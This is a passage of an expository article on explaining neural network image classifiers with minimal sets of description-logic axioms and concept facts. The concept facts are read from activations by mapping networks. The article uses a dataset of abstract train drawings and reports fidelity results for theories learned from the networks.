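# Minimal-Entailment Explanations of Neural Networks: Deriving an Output from a Logical Theory and Observed Concepts

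## What a minimal-entailment explanation is

A minimal-entailment explanation accounts for a neural network's output with a set of statements that together logically entail it, all of which are needed for the derivation. Some of the statements are general axioms about a subject that people have written. Others are facts about one particular input, which small auxiliary classifiers extract from the network's internal state. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, at NOVA University Lisbon, proposed explanations of this kind for image classifiers in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021). They took the notion of a minimal set from research on ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a domain in a logical language.

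The method addresses the opacity of neural networks. A network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives, and the last layer gives the output. Anyone with access to the network can inspect the activations, but nothing indicates what they mean, and there are a great many of them. For one of their networks, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite worked with 10,464 activations per image, taken only from the network's final part. Someone who asks why an image received a certain label usually wants to know what the image shows and why that justifies the label.

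### A train of type B

The images in the 2021 study are simple drawings of trains. The main network in the example is the trained classifier whose output is to be explained. Its only task is to decide whether a train is of "type B". Given an image called i₁, it correctly outputs that the train is of type B.

To justify this output, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used three mapping networks, small classifiers that take the main network's activations as input and predict whether a concept is present. A concept is a property that a person can name and that a train has or lacks. Here, the mapping networks detected LongTrain and FreightTrain but not PassengerTrain. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey of ways to find human concepts inside networks, treats this as a case of probing, the practice of training a classifier on another network's activations, with a knowledge base added.

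Before anyone looks at these results, the axioms about trains leave two possibilities open for a type B train: it is a passenger train or a long freight train. The concept facts settle which. The justification, as de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call the resulting set, has four members:

- LongTrain(i₁): the train in image i₁ is a long train.
- FreightTrain(i₁): the train in image i₁ is a freight train.
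- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain: long freight trains are exactly the trains that are both long trains and freight trains.
- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain: type B trains are exactly the passenger trains and the long freight trains.

The two facts and the definition of a long freight train entail that i₁ shows a long freight train. This and the definition of type B entail that the train is of type B, which matches the main network's output.

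All four members are necessary. Without LongTrain(i₁), the image could show a train of two short freight wagons, which is not of type B. Without FreightTrain(i₁), it could show three empty wagons, which make a long train, but one of type A. Without the definition of LongFreightTrain, that term has no connection to length or freight, so a long train full of freight might not count as a LongFreightTrain. Without the definition of TypeB, nothing connects any kind of train with type B.

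The mapping networks also produced a third fact, that i₁ is not a passenger train. The justification does not include it because the conclusion follows without it.

### The logical vocabulary

The axioms are written in a description logic, one of a family of formal languages for stating how the things in a domain relate. Most description logics are restricted enough that a program called a reasoner can always determine, in finite time, whether a conclusion follows. In *Justification Based Explanation in Ontologies*, Horridge (2011) names three building blocks: concepts, which describe classes of things; individuals, which are single things; and roles, which are relations between things. The train axioms use only one role, "has", which connects a train to its wagons and locomotive.

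| Symbol | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C(a) | a is a C | LongTrain(i₁) |
| ¬C | not a C | ¬PassengerTrain(i₁): i₁ is not a passenger train |
| C ⊓ D | both C and D | LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain |
| C ⊔ D | C or D, or both | PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain |
| ∃has.C | has at least one C | ∃has.PassengerCar: trains with a passenger car |
| ∀has.C | has nothing but Cs | ∀has.(EmptyWagon ⊔ Locomotive) |
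| ≥ 2 has.C | has at least two Cs | ≥ 2 has.FreightWagon |
| C ⊑ D | every C is a D | LongWagon ⊑ Wagon |
| C ≡ D | the Cs and the Ds are the same things | TypeC ≡ RuralTrain ⊔ MixedTrain |
| ⊥ | the concept that nothing falls under | PassengerCar ⊓ FreightWagon ⊑ ⊥: no wagon is both |
| S ⊨ φ | the statements in S entail φ | (⊭ for "do not entail") |

Description logicians divide statements into a TBox and an ABox. The TBox (for "terminology") holds general axioms about how concepts relate, such as the definition of a long freight train. The ABox (for "assertions") holds statements about individuals, such as LongTrain(i₁). In a minimal-entailment explanation, the TBox is the theory of the domain and stays the same for every image, while the ABox holds the concept facts that the mapping networks produce for each image.

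An axiom with ≡ justifies inferences in both directions, whereas one with ⊑ justifies them only from left to right. The train theory contains (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain, so two freight wagons are enough to make a freight train, but nothing about wagons follows from something being a freight train. If the facts contain no statement about PassengerTrain, they leave open whether the train is a passenger train, so a derivation that needs the absence of a property needs that absence as an explicit fact. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore added ¬PassengerTrain(i₁) to the ABox when the mapping network did not detect the concept.

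A set of statements entails a statement φ if φ is true in every interpretation in which all the statements in the set are true. An interpretation is one way the world could be. It fixes a collection of objects and assigns to each concept name the set of objects that fall under it, to each role the pairs of objects it connects, and to each individual name an object. In the example, any interpretation that makes the four members true places i₁ in both the set of long trains and the set of freight trains. So i₁ is in the set of long freight trains, which lies inside TypeB. A single counterexample, such as the train of three empty wagons above, is enough to show that a statement does not follow.

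Description logics of this kind are monotonic, which means that adding statements never removes a conclusion. If S entails φ, so does every set that contains S, because the additional statements can only rule out interpretations. Everyday reasoning is often not monotonic. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In a monotonic logic, withdrawing a conclusion requires removing a statement on which it rests.

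### The formal definition

Let T be the theory, F the set of concept facts about one input, and φ the fact that states the network's output for that input. In the example φ is TypeB(i₁). A set J is a justification for φ if

- J ⊆ T ∪ F, so that every member is an axiom of the theory or a concept fact;
- J ⊨ φ, so that the members together entail the output;
- J′ ⊭ φ for every proper subset J′ of J, so that no smaller selection from J entails it.

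In their introduction, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe justifications a little differently, as minimal sets of axioms that entail the output *together with the observations*. That wording would include every observation, whether or not it contributed. Their formal definition puts the concept facts inside the set, so minimality applies to them too, which is why ¬PassengerTrain(i₁) is left out.

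Because entailment is monotonic, the last condition can be checked by deleting each member of J separately and testing whether the remaining set still entails φ. Every proper subset of J is contained in one of these remaining sets, and if a set doesn't entail φ, neither do its subsets. Four deletions were therefore enough to show that the type B justification is minimal, even though a set of four has fifteen proper subsets.

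A justification is minimal if none of its members can be dropped without losing the conclusion, even if another justification has fewer members. *Axiom Pinpointing* (Peñaloza, 2020), a survey of methods for finding the axioms behind a conclusion, illustrates this with a graph. Each axiom is a road from one place to another, and the conclusion is that one can get from u to w. A justification is then a route from u to w that never visits the same place twice. A route of two roads and a route of five are both justifications, since closing any road on either route breaks it.

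The same happens with trains. Suppose that the mapping networks for i₁ had also reported at least three wagons and at least two freight wagons. The theory has axioms by which three wagons make a long train and two freight wagons make a freight train, so each of the original facts could now give way to a more detailed fact plus an axiom. That makes four justifications for the same output. One has four members, two have five, and one has six:

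- (≥ 3 has.Wagon)(i₁)
- (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon)(i₁)
- (≥ 2 has.LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊑ LongTrain
- (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain
- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain

Nothing can be dropped from this set of six either. It is longer because it starts from the wagons, and some readers may well prefer it for that reason.

Justifications can also differ in substance. An imaginary train with one long passenger car and two freight wagons is of type B both as a passenger train and as a long freight train. If the facts include PassengerTrain for that image, then this fact and the definition of TypeB form a justification with two members, alongside the familiar one with four. The definition of a justification ranks neither above the other. Anyone who wants to show a user only one must choose by another criterion, such as which set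 is smallest or most detailed.

A justification contains no unnecessary axioms, but the axioms in it can have parts that the derivation doesn't use. The definition of TypeB, for example, mentions passenger trains, which play no role in the case of i₁, and it works in both directions although the derivation needs only one. It stays in the set because the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Horridge found that such superfluous parts are common in real ontologies and devised a stricter kind of justification that excludes them. A justification also gives only the premises of a proof and not the steps, so readers of the type B example have to work out for themselves that the two facts first yield a long freight train.

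### The trains, their theory and the networks

The images come from a collection of 500,000 that de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite (2020) generated for *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset*. Each image is 152 × 152 pixels and shows one train in front of a random fragment of a photograph. The trains are modelled on ones that J. Larson and Ryszard Michalski drew in the 1970s for research on learning rules from examples. Each train has a locomotive and up to four wagons. The wagons are long or short, have one of six wall shapes and one of five roof shapes, and may carry geometric figures of various shapes and sizes. The generator tilts the trains at different angles and leaves out up to a tenth of a train's pixels as noise.

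The concepts are defined in terms of these shapes. A wagon with at least one circle inside is a passenger car. A wagon that carries other figures is a freight wagon, and one without figures is empty. A reinforced car has double walls on each side. The complete theory has 26 axioms, many of them routine, such as the rule that no wagon is both empty and a passenger car. Only the following axioms matter for classification.

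| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain | Type A: war trains and empty trains |
| TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain | Type B: passenger trains and long freight trains |
| TypeC ≡ RuralTrain ⊔ MixedTrain | Type C: rural trains and mixed trains |
| ∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ WarTrain | A reinforced car and a passenger car make a war train |
| EmptyTrain ≡ ∀has.(EmptyWagon ⊔ Locomotive) ⊓ ∃has.EmptyWagon | An empty train has empty wagons and no others |
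| ∃has.(PassengerCar ⊓ LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 2 has.PassengerCar) ⊑ PassengerTrain | One long passenger car, or two of any length, make a passenger train |
| LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain | Long freight trains are both long and freight trains |
| (≥ 2 has.LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊑ LongTrain | Two long wagons, or any three, make a long train |
| (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain | Two freight wagons make a freight train |
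| ∃has.EmptyWagon ⊓ ∃has.(PassengerCar ⊔ FreightWagon) ⊓ ¬∃has.LongWagon ⊑ RuralTrain | An empty wagon, a loaded one and no long wagon make a rural train |
| ∃has.FreightWagon ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊓ ∃has.EmptyWagon ⊑ MixedTrain | One wagon of each kind makes a mixed train |

Each image carries 39 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as LongTrain or EmptyWagon. Some labels come directly from the program that drew the train, and de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues explain that the rest come from reasoning with the axioms. Because the theory helped produce the labels, it is correct by construction for these images. This makes the collection a clean test bed, but an easier one than medicine or driving, where nobody can be sure the axioms are right.

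de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three main networks, one for each type of train. They call them NN_A, NN_B and NN_C. All three are convolutional networks, a standard design for images in which the early layers scan the picture for local patterns. Their architectures differ, but each ends in fully connected layers and a single output neuron. Each network learned from 25,000 images, half of them of its type, and reached an accuracy of about 99% on 10,000 test images. During training the networks received only the label for their own type. They had no access to the theory or to labels such as LongTrain, so whatever the mapping networks find in the activations got there as a by-product of learning to recognise the type.

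### Origins in ontology debugging

People used justifications to repair ontologies long before applying them to neural networks. Ontologies can be very large; Horridge's example, the medical ontology SNOMED, has more than 500,000 axioms. A mistake in one part of an ontology can produce an absurd conclusion in another, and its maintainers then have to find the axioms that caused it.

Suppose an author adds the axiom FreightWagon ⊑ PassengerCar to the train theory by mistake. The theory already rules out any wagon being both, so FreightWagon becomes unsatisfiable, meaning that there can be no freight wagons. The justification for this conclusion consists of the new axiom and the axiom that separates the two kinds of wagon. Deleting either one removes the problem, and an author who sees them side by side can quickly tell which to delete. If a conclusion has several justifications, the author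 has to remove an axiom from each.

According to Horridge's history of the field, earlier systems explained a conclusion by presenting all or part of a proof, closely tied to the reasoner's procedure. This changed between 2003 and 2005. In *Non-Standard Reasoning Services for the Debugging of Description Logic Terminologies*, Schlobach and Cornet (2003) developed methods to pinpoint contradictions in DICE, a medical terminology for intensive care. They introduced minimal sets of axioms that make a concept unsatisfiable, which they called "minimal unsatisfiability-preserving sub-TBoxes", or MUPS. At the time, Horridge writes, developers had little to guide them beyond error messages and class names in red, and they deleted axioms by trial and error until the problem disappeared. Bijan Parsia and Aditya Kalyanpur then brought justifications to a wide group of users through the ontology editor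 Swoop, and other editors followed.

Minimal-entailment explanations are also called MinAs in description logic. Peñaloza lists equivalents in neighbouring fields, including MUSes (minimal unsatisfiable subformulae) in propositional logic and "causes" in database theory.

A justification plays a different role for a neural network than for an ontology. In ontology debugging, the conclusion follows from the ontology alone, so the axioms in the justification are responsible for it. A network computes its output through arithmetic on activations, without using the theory, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite themselves caution that their justifications do not necessarily represent how the network produced its output. The output may also not follow from the theory and the facts, in which case no justification exists.

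Every minimal-entailment explanation depends on a theory that people write or a program learns, concept facts that the mapping networks obtain from the activations, and an output from the main network. The reasoner checks only that the output follows from the theory and the facts. True axioms and facts cannot entail a false output, so when the train networks misclassify an image, as they do about one time in a hundred, a justification can exist only if the theory or the concept facts also contain an error.

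## Choosing or learning the logical theory

A mapping network can detect that an image shows a freight train, but this can help justify the main network's output only if an axiom connects freight trains with that output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore look for an ontology that covers the domain of the network's task and contains a concept analogous to each output. For the train networks, those concepts are TypeA, TypeB and TypeC. Anyone who finds a suitable public ontology can use it unchanged, but De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite designed their own for the trains.

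Even a very large ontology may lack the axioms needed to derive a network's outputs. For example, if a network sorted patients into those to admit and those to send home, a medical ontology with thousands of diseases would support no conclusion about either output until someone added axioms about which conditions call for admission. Whoever writes these axioms also decides how detailed a justification can be, since it can use only terms that occur in the theory.

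### Relevant concepts

Each concept fact requires a mapping network, and each mapping network requires labelled images, so it matters which concepts are worth the effort. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call a concept relevant to another if, in some circumstances, knowing that the first applies allows one to infer the second. Formally, C₁ is relevant to C₂ under a theory T if there is a set A of atomic facts, or negations of such facts, for which

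- T ∪ A ⊭ C₂(x), so the facts in A do not yet settle that x is a C₂;
- T ∪ A ∪ {C₁(x)} ⊨ C₂(x), so adding that x is a C₁ settles it;
- T ∪ A ∪ {C₁(x)} ⊭ ⊥, so the enlarged set contains no contradiction.

The third condition is there because a contradictory set entails every statement. Without it, any concept would count as relevant to any other, since one could put ¬C₁(x) into A, add C₁(x), and derive anything. A concept is relevant to a network if it is relevant to the concept analogous to one of the network's outputs.

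LongTrain is relevant to TypeB. If A contains only FreightTrain(x), it does not determine whether x is of type B, because a train of two short freight wagons is a freight train but not of type B. Adding LongTrain(x) makes x a long freight train, and therefore of type B. The theory allows a train to be both long and a freight train.

RuralTrain is not relevant to TypeB. The concept appears in only two axioms, one by which certain trains are rural and another by which rural trains are of type C. Suppose a set of facts A leaves open whether x is of type B. Then there is an interpretation in which A is true and x is not of type B. Adding x to the rural trains and the type C trains in that interpretation violates no axiom and still leaves x outside type B. The only facts this change could falsify are ¬RuralTrain(x) and ¬TypeC(x), and if A contains either, adding RuralTrain(x) to A produces a contradiction.

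The definition is broader than it may seem, because a concept needs only one favourable set of facts to count as relevant. Taken literally, it makes "has a wagon with an open roof" relevant, although De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite list that concept as irrelevant to all three train networks. Suppose A describes a train with two freight wagons, one long and one short, neither with an open roof. This is a freight train, but it may not be a long one. If it also has a wagon with an open roof, it must have a third wagon, which makes it a long train and therefore type B. The definition excludes concepts that can never contribute to a derivation, but it does not measure how often the others do. Choosing concepts therefore still takes judgement, and the choice affects how well the mapping networks work, since they usually detect relevant concepts more accurately than irrelevant ones.

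### One-way and two-way axioms

Each train network outputs yes or no, and a user may want a justification for "not type B" as much as for "type B". The form of the axioms determines whether such a justification exists.

An equivalence can be used to derive either that an image belongs to a class or that it does not. Suppose the mapping networks find that image i₂ shows neither a passenger train nor a long train. The definition LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain implies that a train that is not long is not a long freight train. The definition TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain implies that a train that is neither a passenger train nor a long freight train is not of type B. The justification for ¬TypeB(i₂) consists of the two negative facts and the two definitions.

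If the mapping networks work at the level of wagons and find fewer than two freight wagons in i₂, this does not determine whether i₂ is a freight train. The axiom (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain holds in only one direction, so i₂ may be a freight train for some other reason.

The train theory's axioms about passenger, war, rural, mixed, long and freight trains are all one-way. Facts about wagons can therefore establish that a train is of a given type (A, B or C), but never that it is not. Nor can one rule out a type by elimination, since no axiom makes the types exclusive. For example, a train with a reinforced car and a long passenger car is of both type A and type B. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested their justifications only on trains of the type that each network had learned to recognise, so they never had to derive a negative output.

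Replacing ⊑ with ≡ would close the gap. This would be safe for the trains, because the people who made the images know every condition that makes a train a freight train. In medicine, someone writing a theory may know three causes of a symptom without knowing whether there is a fourth. An equivalence would then allow the false conclusion that a patient with none of the three cannot have the symptom.

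### Unknown facts and false facts

Description logics follow the open-world assumption, under which a statement that the axioms and facts neither prove nor disprove is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, which is common in databases, such a statement is taken to be false. Most people read a railway timetable this way. If it lists no train at noon, they conclude that there is none.

Consider an image i₃ with a single wagon, which is empty. Anyone who looks at it can see an empty train, which is of type A. Suppose, however, that the only concept fact is that the train has an empty wagon. An empty train must have no other kind of wagon, and the facts leave open whether there is a loaded wagon further along. The reasoner therefore cannot derive type A. It can do so once the facts include two explicit absences:

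- (∃has.EmptyWagon)(i₃): the train has an empty wagon.
- (¬∃has.PassengerCar)(i₃): it has no passenger car.
- (¬∃has.FreightWagon)(i₃): it has no freight wagon.
- An axiom by which everything a train has is a wagon or a locomotive.
- Wagon ≡ EmptyWagon ⊔ PassengerCar ⊔ FreightWagon: every wagon is one of these three kinds.
- EmptyTrain ≡ ∀has.(EmptyWagon ⊔ Locomotive) ⊓ ∃has.EmptyWagon.
- TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain.

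The two absences and the axiom about kinds of wagon entail that every wagon in the train is empty, and the rest of the derivation is short. All seven members are necessary. Without the one about locomotives, for example, the train might have a part that is neither a wagon nor a locomotive.

When a mapping network does not detect a concept, users of the method add the concept's negation as a fact, such as ¬PassengerTrain(i₁). A concept without a mapping network remains unknown.

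A closed-world language would supply the absences automatically. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, a set of slides by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues about this line of work, mentions answer set programming as an alternative to description logic. In that language, a rule can treat a statement as false if it can't be derived. But entailment would no longer be monotonic, so deleting members one at a time would no longer be enough to prove that a justification is minimal.

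### The same train at different levels of detail

Return to i₁, the long freight train of type B, and assume again that it has at least three wagons, of which at least two carry freight. An author who thinks in terms of whole trains might write only

TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain

and train a mapping network for LongFreightTrain. The justification then has two members, the fact LongFreightTrain(i₁) and this axiom. An author who thinks in terms of wagons might write

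TypeB ≡ ∃has.(LongWagon ⊓ PassengerCar) ⊔ ((≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊓ (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon)).

The justification now consists of the number of wagons, the number of freight wagons and the axiom. A reader can check it by counting wagons in the picture, whereas the two-member version is useful only to someone who already knows what a long freight train is. An even lower-level theory could describe the figures drawn inside the wagons, and would justify the same output without mentioning freight.

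The main network and its activations are the same in each case. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ask how much a justification then depends on the ontology and how much on the network, and they answer with a comparison. People can understand a geometric phenomenon without knowing any coordinate system. After learning Cartesian coordinates, which locate a point by two distances, they can use them to explain the phenomenon. They would have given a different explanation if they had learned polar coordinates, which use one distance and an angle. Probably neither explanation would literally match their inner understanding, but both would be "meaningful and plausible, which is often enough".

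The comparison works for theories that can be translated into each other, as Cartesian and polar coordinates can. The equations x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ convert between the two systems, and every statement about a curve in one has an equivalent in the other. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 becomes r = 1. Replacing "passenger car" with "wagon that contains a circle" in a theory is a similarly harmless change.

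Theories at different levels of detail usually cannot be translated in both directions. The wagons of i₁ determine that it is a long freight train, but "long freight train" does not determine the wagons, since three short ones or two long ones would fit that description. A reader given only the coarse justification therefore has less information. More fundamentally, two coordinate systems that locate the same point are equally correct, but two theories that assign the same type to every available image may not be equally good accounts of the network. They can name different properties, such as the cargo in one and the number of wagons in the other, and the network may respond to only one of these, however plausible both theories sound.

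### Learning a theory from the network

A theory written by people describes the domain, whether or not the network has learned anything like it. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, developed a procedure that instead learns the theory from the network's own behaviour. People still choose the concepts, but a program finds the axioms that connect them with the outputs. Fulde (2023), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, a review with the same title, describes how it works:

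1. Experts choose concepts that may bear on the output and label some images with them. In most of the train experiments, 800 labelled images served to train each mapping network.
2. The researchers train one mapping network per concept and discard every concept whose mapping network has an accuracy below 90%.
3. They run 3,000 images through the main network and the remaining mapping networks. This gives an output and a set of concept facts for each image.
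4. They pass these results to DL-Learner, a program that searches for definitions in description logic. The images that the main network assigned to the type are its positive examples, and all others are negative examples.
5. DL-Learner returns a definition of the output concept. The researchers used an algorithm that favours short definitions.

Let B be the concept facts for all the images. For type B, the program looks for a set of axioms H such that B ∪ H ⊨ TypeB(i) for every positive example i, and B ∪ H ⊭ TypeB(i) for every negative one. B ∪ H need not entail ¬TypeB(i) for the negative examples. The examples come from the main network's outputs, not the correct types, so an ideal H would also reproduce the network's mistakes.

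Ferreira and colleagues again used one main network for each type of train, and in their first experiment they offered DL-Learner eleven concepts, some about trains and some about wagons. The most frequent result of twenty repetitions was this theory:

- TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain
- TypeB ≡ (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain)
- TypeC ≡ MixedTrain ⊔ RuralTrain

For types A and C, these are the definitions in the original ontology, which DL-Learner had not seen. The definition of type B has an extra condition that a passenger train must not be empty, although no train in the images is both a passenger train and empty. The condition probably compensates for errors, since a mapping network may occasionally detect both in the same image. It also changes the justifications for type B, because under the open-world assumption the derivation now needs ¬EmptyTrain(i) in addition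 to PassengerTrain(i) and the axiom.

### Fidelity at each level of abstraction

Fidelity is the share of images on which a theory, applied to the facts from the mapping networks, gives the same output as the main network. Leite and colleagues report these averages, in per cent, for different sets of concepts:

| Concepts offered | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven, at mixed levels | 99.72 | 98.71 | 99.33 |
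| Six, about whole trains | 99.76 | 98.82 | 99.46 |
| Ten, about wagons | 94.55 | 97.50 | 98.16 |
| Five that do not suffice | 50.16 | 92.53 | 76.78 |

With the six concepts about whole trains, DL-Learner found definitions logically equivalent to the original ones. These definitions gave the correct type for every image when applied to the correct labels instead of the mapping networks' outputs.

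Wagons are harder because the definitions must be longer. For type A, the program returned

TypeA ≡ (∃has.PassengerCar ⊔ ¬∃has.FreightWagon) ⊓ (∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊔ ¬∃has.PassengerCar).

This is right for every train in the images, although it looks odd. If a train has a passenger car, the second bracket requires a reinforced car too, which makes it a war train. If it has no passenger car, the first bracket rules out freight, so all its wagons are empty. The lower average for network A must come from other runs, and the reported spread of about ten percentage points suggests that a few of them did much worse.

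For type B, DL-Learner returned the one-line wagon definition used for i₁ above. This definition excludes some trains that the original theory includes, such as one with just two short passenger cars. DL-Learner could have used the concept "at least two passenger cars" but did not. Fidelity was still 97.5% because the omitted trains are rare. If the main network correctly recognises one of them, its output cannot be derived from the learned theory. A short theory with high fidelity can therefore still fail systematically on a recognisable group of inputs.

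The concepts in the bottom row of the table are unsuitable because none of the five concerns reinforced cars or empty wagons. For type A, the program found no useful definition and returned TypeA ≡ ⊤, where ⊤ is the concept that everything falls under. A theory that assigns every train to type A scores 50%, because half the images are of that type, so 50% is the baseline for fidelity on these data. Over twenty random sets of five concepts, the average fidelity was 72.6%.

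Fulde doubts that the figures would stay close to 100% outside this setting. The drawings vary in a few almost discrete features, which makes high accuracy easy to reach, and fidelity depends heavily on the accuracy of the mapping networks. When Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of images used to train the mapping networks from 50 to 1,200, the correlation between fidelity and average mapping accuracy was 0.82. Fulde adds that finding and labelling suitable concepts could be hopeless for models that recognise thousands of things. That criticism applies equally to hand-written theories, which need labelled images for the same purpose.

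### Do learned theories capture more than correlations?

In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (2025), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite criticize the procedure they had helped develop. They write that because it learns from a set of observations, it "mostly captures correlations" between concepts and outputs and is therefore unsuitable for working out what the network would do if a concept were different. In the same passage, they call the learned theories faithful to the network's internal classification process.

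The row of unsuitable concepts contains a clear illustration. For type B, DL-Learner returned

TypeB ≡ (≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊔ LongFreightTrain.

By this definition, a train of three empty wagons is type B, which is false. The theory still agrees with the main network on 92.5% of images, because most trains with three or more wagons happen to carry enough freight. Someone who used the theory to predict the effect of emptying all of a train's wagons would probably be wrong.

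High fidelity is only weak evidence against the objection. The main networks are about 99% accurate, so any correct theory with accurate concept facts will agree with them on about 99% of images, regardless of how the networks compute their outputs. Even the original ontology, which was written without reference to any network, would agree with them this often.

Ferreira and colleagues have a better reply in an experiment that Fulde describes. They added four traffic signals to each image of a train, two at the top and two at the bottom, and trained 50 main networks to detect whether any signal was on. In every image, a top signal was on exactly when a bottom signal was on. A network could succeed by using either pair, so no one could tell from its outputs alone which pair it used.

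When DL-Learner received the correct labels as its concept facts, it always returned On ≡ BottomLeftOn ⊔ BottomRightOn. Fulde attributes this choice to the program's deterministic search. With facts from mapping networks, the theories used the bottom signals for 42% of the main networks, the top signals for 22%, and other combinations for the remaining 36%. A likely reason is that a main network that ignores the top signals retains little information about them in its activations, so its mapping networks for those signals make more errors and DL-Learner gets better results with the bottom ones.

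So the learned theories reflect differences between networks that correlations in the data cannot show. But they are still based on observation. A mapping network can find a signal in the activations even if the output does not depend on it, and testing for that dependence requires changing the activations.

The experiment is also relevant to methods that learn rules from labels alone. In 2017, Sarker and colleagues used ontologies as background knowledge to find formulas that explain a network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite object that this method captures only the relation between inputs and outputs, and needs data labelled with the required concepts. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs* (2022) likewise treats the classifier as a black box and describes its behaviour with first-order rules in the vocabulary of a knowledge graph, a structured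 collection of facts about a domain. Such methods have the practical advantage of working without access to the activations. For the traffic signals, though, they would be unable to distinguish a network that uses the top pair from one that uses the bottom pair.

Another approach makes the logic part of the classifier. In an entropy-based method from 2021, a network takes human concepts as inputs, and a training penalty pushes it to rely on only a few of them, so that a program can extract short logical formulas. If this network makes the actual predictions, the formulas describe the system in use and are not a separate theory fitted to its outputs. However, the classifier must be built this way from the start, whereas Ferreira and colleagues can work with a network that already exists.

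Papi's 2025 research proposal, *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models*, sets a stricter requirement for explaining an existing classifier. An explanation is a formula in the ontology's vocabulary that provably applies to the input, and the classifier must give the same class to every input to which the formula provably applies. For i₁, LongFreightTrain(x) would qualify only if the network classified every long freight train as type B. A single exception would disqualify the formula, but the justification for i₁ would remain valid. Papi connects the classifier's numerical inputs to the ontology with hand-written rules, which can be one-way or two-way like the train axioms. The results so far are theoretical and cover a restricted description logic with inputs that take finitely many values. Even in this setting, checking whether a formula is an explanation is coNP-complete,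 so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

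## Reading concept facts from a network's activations

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite obtain the concept facts for an image from the main network's activations, using one mapping network for each concept. If a person wrote down the facts by looking at the image, the justification would not depend on the network. The mapping networks only receive copies of the activations, so the main network stays unchanged.

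### From activations to a fact

For the concept LongTrain and the network NN_B, which recognises type B trains, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect 2,000 images with labels for whether the train is long: 800 to train the mapping network, 200 to choose between versions of it (the validation set) and 1,000 to test it. Half the trains in each set are long.
2. Run each image through NN_B and record the activations that enter its fully connected layers and those that these layers produce. This gives 10,464 numbers per image.
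3. Train the mapping network to predict the label from these numbers.
4. Run a new image i through NN_B and pass the activations to the mapping network. Its output is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the train is long.
5. If this number is above a threshold, add LongTrain(i) to the concept facts. Otherwise add ¬LongTrain(i). De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite do not state their threshold, but 0.5 is the usual choice.

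They tried two designs. The smaller one is a single neuron, which computes

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b).

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b are learned in training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. This is a linear classifier because each activation counts for or against the concept with a fixed weight. The larger design has layers of ten and five neurons before the output neuron, so the effect of one activation can depend on others.

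De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite argue that linear classifiers are generally not enough for concepts like those in an ontology. However, in a later experiment on the same images, reported in *Ontology Concept Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Ponomarev and Agafonov found that a linear classifier made of a single neuron could reliably detect most relevant concepts from some layer of the main network, although a larger design was more accurate.

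### Accuracy on relevant and irrelevant concepts

Detecting reinforced cars can help a network recognise type A trains, but detecting open roofs does not. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested whether the activations reflect this difference, using eleven concepts on each of the three main networks and averaging over twenty repetitions.

The mapping networks usually detected relevant concepts most accurately and irrelevant ones least accurately. Accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 99.5% for the four best relevant concepts of each main network, compared with 50% for guessing. No mapping network could detect open roofs from any of the main networks.

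Some concepts may be harder to see than others, so it is more informative to compare main networks on the same concept. Reinforced cars were easier to detect from NN_A than from the networks for which that concept is irrelevant, and the same was true of rural trains and NN_C. Each comparison used the same images and mapping network designs, so the difference must come from what the main networks had learned.

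There were two kinds of exception. LongTrain is irrelevant to type C, but the mapping networks could detect it from NN_C. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to a bias in the data, as most type C trains are long. The theory accounts for part of the bias, because a mixed train has at least three wagons, one of each kind, and is therefore long. A network that learns from examples can use length as a clue to type C even though the definition doesn't mention it.

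In NN_B, by contrast, long wagons were hard to detect even though they are relevant to type B. One long passenger car makes a passenger train, and two long wagons make a long train. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call the concept redundant here, because a separate record of long wagons adds nothing once the activations indicate whether the train is a passenger train and whether it is long.

### Comparison with networks trained on the images

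Someone with labelled images of long trains could also train an ordinary image classifier to recognise them, without using the main network. To find out which approach needs fewer labels, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained convolutional networks on the images for the same twelve combinations of concept and main network. They chose among 22 designs for these classifiers by validation accuracy, compared with two for the mapping networks.

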